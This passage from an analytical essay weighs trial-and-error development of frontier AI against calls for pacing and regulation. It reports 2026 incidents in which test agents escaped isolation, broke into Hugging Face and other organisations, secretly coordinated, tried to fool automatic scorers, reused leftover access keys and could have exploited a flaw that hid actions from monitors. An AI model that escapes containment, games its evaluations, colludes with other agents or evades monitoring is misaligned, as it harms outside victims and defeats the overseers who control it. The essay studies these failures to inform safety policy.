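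| Open-weight general model | Free publication below a capability threshold; above it, independent tests and hosted access first | Defences improve enough that the ability no longer does serious harm | New tools or fine-tuning take the published model past the threshold |
| Frontier agent with internet access | Permission for each stage, with outside evaluation, limited connections, a cap on the number of copies and rapid incident reports | Independent evidence that the limits hold even when the agent tries to get round them | The agent crosses a capability threshold, or gets past its limits in a test |

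## Whether frontier AI can still be developed by trial and error

A rule that frontier agents need permission at every stage would change how the leading companies work. They have mostly relied on *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a model, watching what people do with it and using what they learn to improve the next one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". A few weeks later, in *Our Approach to AI Safety*, it said that research and testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse a model, and that this is why "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making AI safer.

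A faulty update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows trial and error working. The new version did well in OpenAI's main tests but flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. Users complained, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw the update. It then added checks for flattery to its release process.

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt, since schools and banks can cope with several small changes more easily than with one large one. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company recalled that it had treated GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, with great caution in 2019, when it expected AI with broad human-level abilities to arrive at a single moment. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

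This is Gans's case for learning by doing. The flattery met the argument's conditions, since users noticed it soon and OpenAI could undo it. OpenAI also earns money from its releases, so it would have reason to favour the policy even if the argument were weaker.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case for trial and error that doesn't depend on trusting the developers. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI methods improve faster than companies can build useful products from them, and that people and organisations adopt those products more slowly still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital won't let software make important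 decisions until the software has proved reliable in less important ones, so people should have time to find the faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the model is often the wrong place to put a safeguard. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would require increasingly intrusive controls as the models became cheaper to build, and would leave everyone exposed to those companies' failures. They prefer resilience, as Wildavsky did.

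They do want controls on AI agents, including audits, monitoring and tight limits on what an agent can access. But their argument depends on people continuing to grant power to AI systems a little at a time. An agent that can take access without permission could gain power without waiting for an institution such as a hospital to adopt it.

### Only one critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, think trial and error must fail at the most important point. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has four main steps.

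1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals. Training shapes them, and nobody can reliably tell what goals have resulted.
2. Developers can safely test and correct only systems that are too weak to overpower them.
3. A system that could overpower its makers would have options that every earlier system lacked, so good behaviour in earlier tests would say little about what it would do.
4. If its goals turned out to be wrong, its makers could no longer correct it.

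The safety method therefore has to work the first time on a kind of system that nobody has tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but some faults appear only in space, when they can no longer retrieve the probe. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

The fourth step follows if a system can overpower everyone, but the third is more open to dispute. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that developers have to get the first critical attempt right but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand. Capability grows in steps, so the last system that people can control should resemble the first one they can't. Weaker systems may deceive and cheat in milder ways, and researchers can use those failures to develop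 methods, then check whether the methods still work on the next model.

Earlier technologies support both sides. Hecht's findings about milder software failures favour Christiano's reply, but the successful test before Castle Bravo did not reveal the error. The size of the steps between generations of AI also matters. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of building their successors, one generation may differ from the next by much more than in the past.

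### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and was running them as agents in an isolated environment. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked spoiling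 their own results to get information for the others.

The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August, shows how many warnings came first.

- *8–13 May:* During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to get round the block on internet access. Others began leaving messages for one another.
- *26 May:* By this date, agents had succeeded in reaching the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
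- *27 June:* A security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message system. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- *5 July:* After an internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- *8 July:* Agents reached the internet again, through a different weakness.
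- *11–13 July:* Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- *19–20 July:* Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI therefore took 55 days after the first known escape to understand what was happening. It stopped all work on the main model involved on 25 July. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it watches. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

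Other failures came to light over the following weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth case in September, so either the July count had been incomplete or the problem had recurred. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans.

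On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

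| Episode | Scale | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 700 agents | OpenAI linked it to its own agents a week after the attack ended | Main model shut down, stricter isolation, wider monitoring, two-week training pause |
| Anthropic models break into outside organisations, from April | Three organisations, later four | Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July | Outside cyber tests halted, some training paused for several weeks |
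| OpenAI agent reaches the internet, 20 September | One agent, which consulted a chatbot | 15 minutes | 11-day training pause, then training without live internet access |

### The six tests

The harm was limited in every case, mostly by luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the goal of passing a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning is not a measurement, but nothing in the design of the July test would have prevented greater harm if the agents had had a different goal.

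OpenAI noticed the July attack late, after an outside victim had. It was much quicker by September, when its monitoring system flagged an escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the July escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

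These are OpenAI's own figures, and the replay is the easier test, because the company already knew what had gone wrong when it built the system. The September case is better evidence, but by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, one success in one attempt is compatible with a monitor that catches only one escape in 20. Any escapes the monitor missed would not appear in the count.

OpenAI traced the cause fairly well. It found that training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and that agents shared information improperly more often as training went on. Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

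The two reports still disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the answers online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent trying to deceive the scorer. METR's investigators spent only six days on site, covered one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR has since urged deeper independent inquiries into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address it. The Decoder reports that these inquiries could take weeks or months.

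OpenAI could also withdraw the model, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. But it found and shut down another version on 29 July, four days after it had stopped work on the main model. Stopping a model also doesn't necessarily remove what it has left in a computer system. On 19 July, agents from a different model had used access keys left behind by earlier agents to regain control of an internal service. If the agents had copied a model to computers outside the company, withdrawal might have been impossible.

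Whether small failures resemble the large one is the hardest test to judge. The July agents cheated, cooperated without permission and researched ways to tamper with their own records, all of which safety researchers had feared from stronger systems. This supports Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. But the agents stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. The incident therefore provides little practice at catching a system that hides its plans from people, the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

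### Learning that worked, or warnings that came too late

Someone who favours trial and error can point to OpenAI's improvement over ten weeks. In July it needed an outside victim's help to understand what had happened, and by September it was investigating an escape during the training run. The economic damage was minimal, both companies disclosed their failures, and other developers could learn from them, much as airlines learned from NASA's reports of near misses. The worst failures happened without the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product, which reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold in its preliminary experiments.

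Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also fits much of what went wrong. The agents shared login details, a service connected environments that should have been separate, and staff let a suspicious test continue. Security engineers know how to fix such mistakes without solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

The opposite reading is that OpenAI kept closing known routes out, but its agents kept finding new ones. This reading starts with the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. On 5 and 6 July, the company repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but agents were out again on 8 July. It tightened security in August, and another agent got out in September. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI set its own agents to attack the remaining services that had some connection to the outside.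 They found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers METR and Redwood also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its products' safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

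Newer models have not clearly become better behaved. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise doesn't prove that Astra was more likely to attempt an attack, because a more skilful model also completes more of the attacks it starts, though the reason makes little difference to a potential victim.

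The evidence suggests that OpenAI has become much better at detecting escapes, but it is less clear how much better it has become at preventing them. Fast detection is enough when the harm takes hours, as it did in July, but not when an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes or switch off the monitor first.

The incidents also expose a gap in the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI's argument is about what people learn from public use of a model, but the main model in the July attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened during testing or training. Releasing products gradually does not limit harm at that stage, so trial and error has to begin inside the company, with someone able to stop the trial.

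### The debate over pacing

An open letter had already asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, as discussed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the blogger thezvi. On 12 September Amodei went further and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misbehaving swarm might do.

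He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Today's models do misbehave in relevant ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. In the terms of the economic models, learning by waiting has become more productive.

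Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow down. He suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), but withholding a release would not have prevented the July attack.

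In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) did not want the industry to set its own pace. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

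The US government rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reason, "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The best argument for the government's position is that a slowdown in one country may let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei shares part of this concern, since he wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But he thinks America's lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

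The government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help each country learn from the other's mistakes, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

Others would write rules only as evidence of danger appears. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, leans this way and cites Amodei's own statement that an honest search for danger must allow for finding none. It objects that many bills treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. The July attack gives this view some support, because a law written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have addressed agents leaving one another messages in a test environment.

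Waiting for harm before regulating works only if lawmakers can then act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. A rule that comes several years after the first observed harm is adequate only if people can tolerate the harm until then.

### Developments since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now trains them without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. This process resembles the staged trial a regulator might demand, except that OpenAI designs the stages and reviews its own results. Its Safety and Security Committee,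 which oversees some of these decisions, is part of the OpenAI foundation's board.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. Under the plan, a government authority could block a model it considered unsafe. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

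Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

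A rough calculation shows how much these waiting periods might slow progress. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days, each model depends on help from the last, and work on the next one stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50 per cent. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so only a 90-day wait would roughly cancel the acceleration. In practice researchers would carry on with older models, so the effect would be smaller.

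Outsiders can't easily check these commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. Anthropic sets this limit itself and can change it, whereas in the speed-limit model the regulator sets the limit from its own evidence.

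In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the embedded evaluators who were supposed to solve this problem have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a careless company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without becoming safer.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would support an international version of this ban. A ban in one country would not remove the danger from other countries, and regulators would need a way to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it.

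### What would change each side's mind

Developers who defend trial and error should become less confident if outsiders keep finding serious failures before they do, or if an agent hides an attack from human reviewers. They should also become less confident if a model shows a dangerous ability that tests on the previous model gave no reason to expect, because their method relies on each system being a guide to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to reconsider if companies gave agents control of important systems without first testing them on minor ones, or if agents regularly took such control themselves. The July attack is already some evidence of agents taking control.

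Good results on weaker systems will do less to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a system able to overpower people to behave differently. They might be persuaded by a theory that predicted, before training, what goals a model would acquire, if its predictions held for several generations of models and when a model believed nobody was watching. Their position is hard to test because, if they are right, the decisive observation would come too late. That doesn't make them wrong, but people have to judge the case largely on the reasoning.

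Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi notes that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. The commitment would be worth more if Anthropic named the result that would trigger it. The US government has not named such a result either. The government's objection about rivals would be weaker if it had a reliable way to check whether China was keeping to a shared limit.

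The two sides could also agree on a test in advance. Before each new model, its developer would publish a forecast, based on the previous model, of how the new one will misbehave, and an outside group would design the situations used to check the forecast. If the forecasts held for several generations, Christiano's claim that weaker systems give useful warnings would gain support. If new models kept failing in ways nobody had forecast, there would be much less reason to expect a warning before the failure that matters most.
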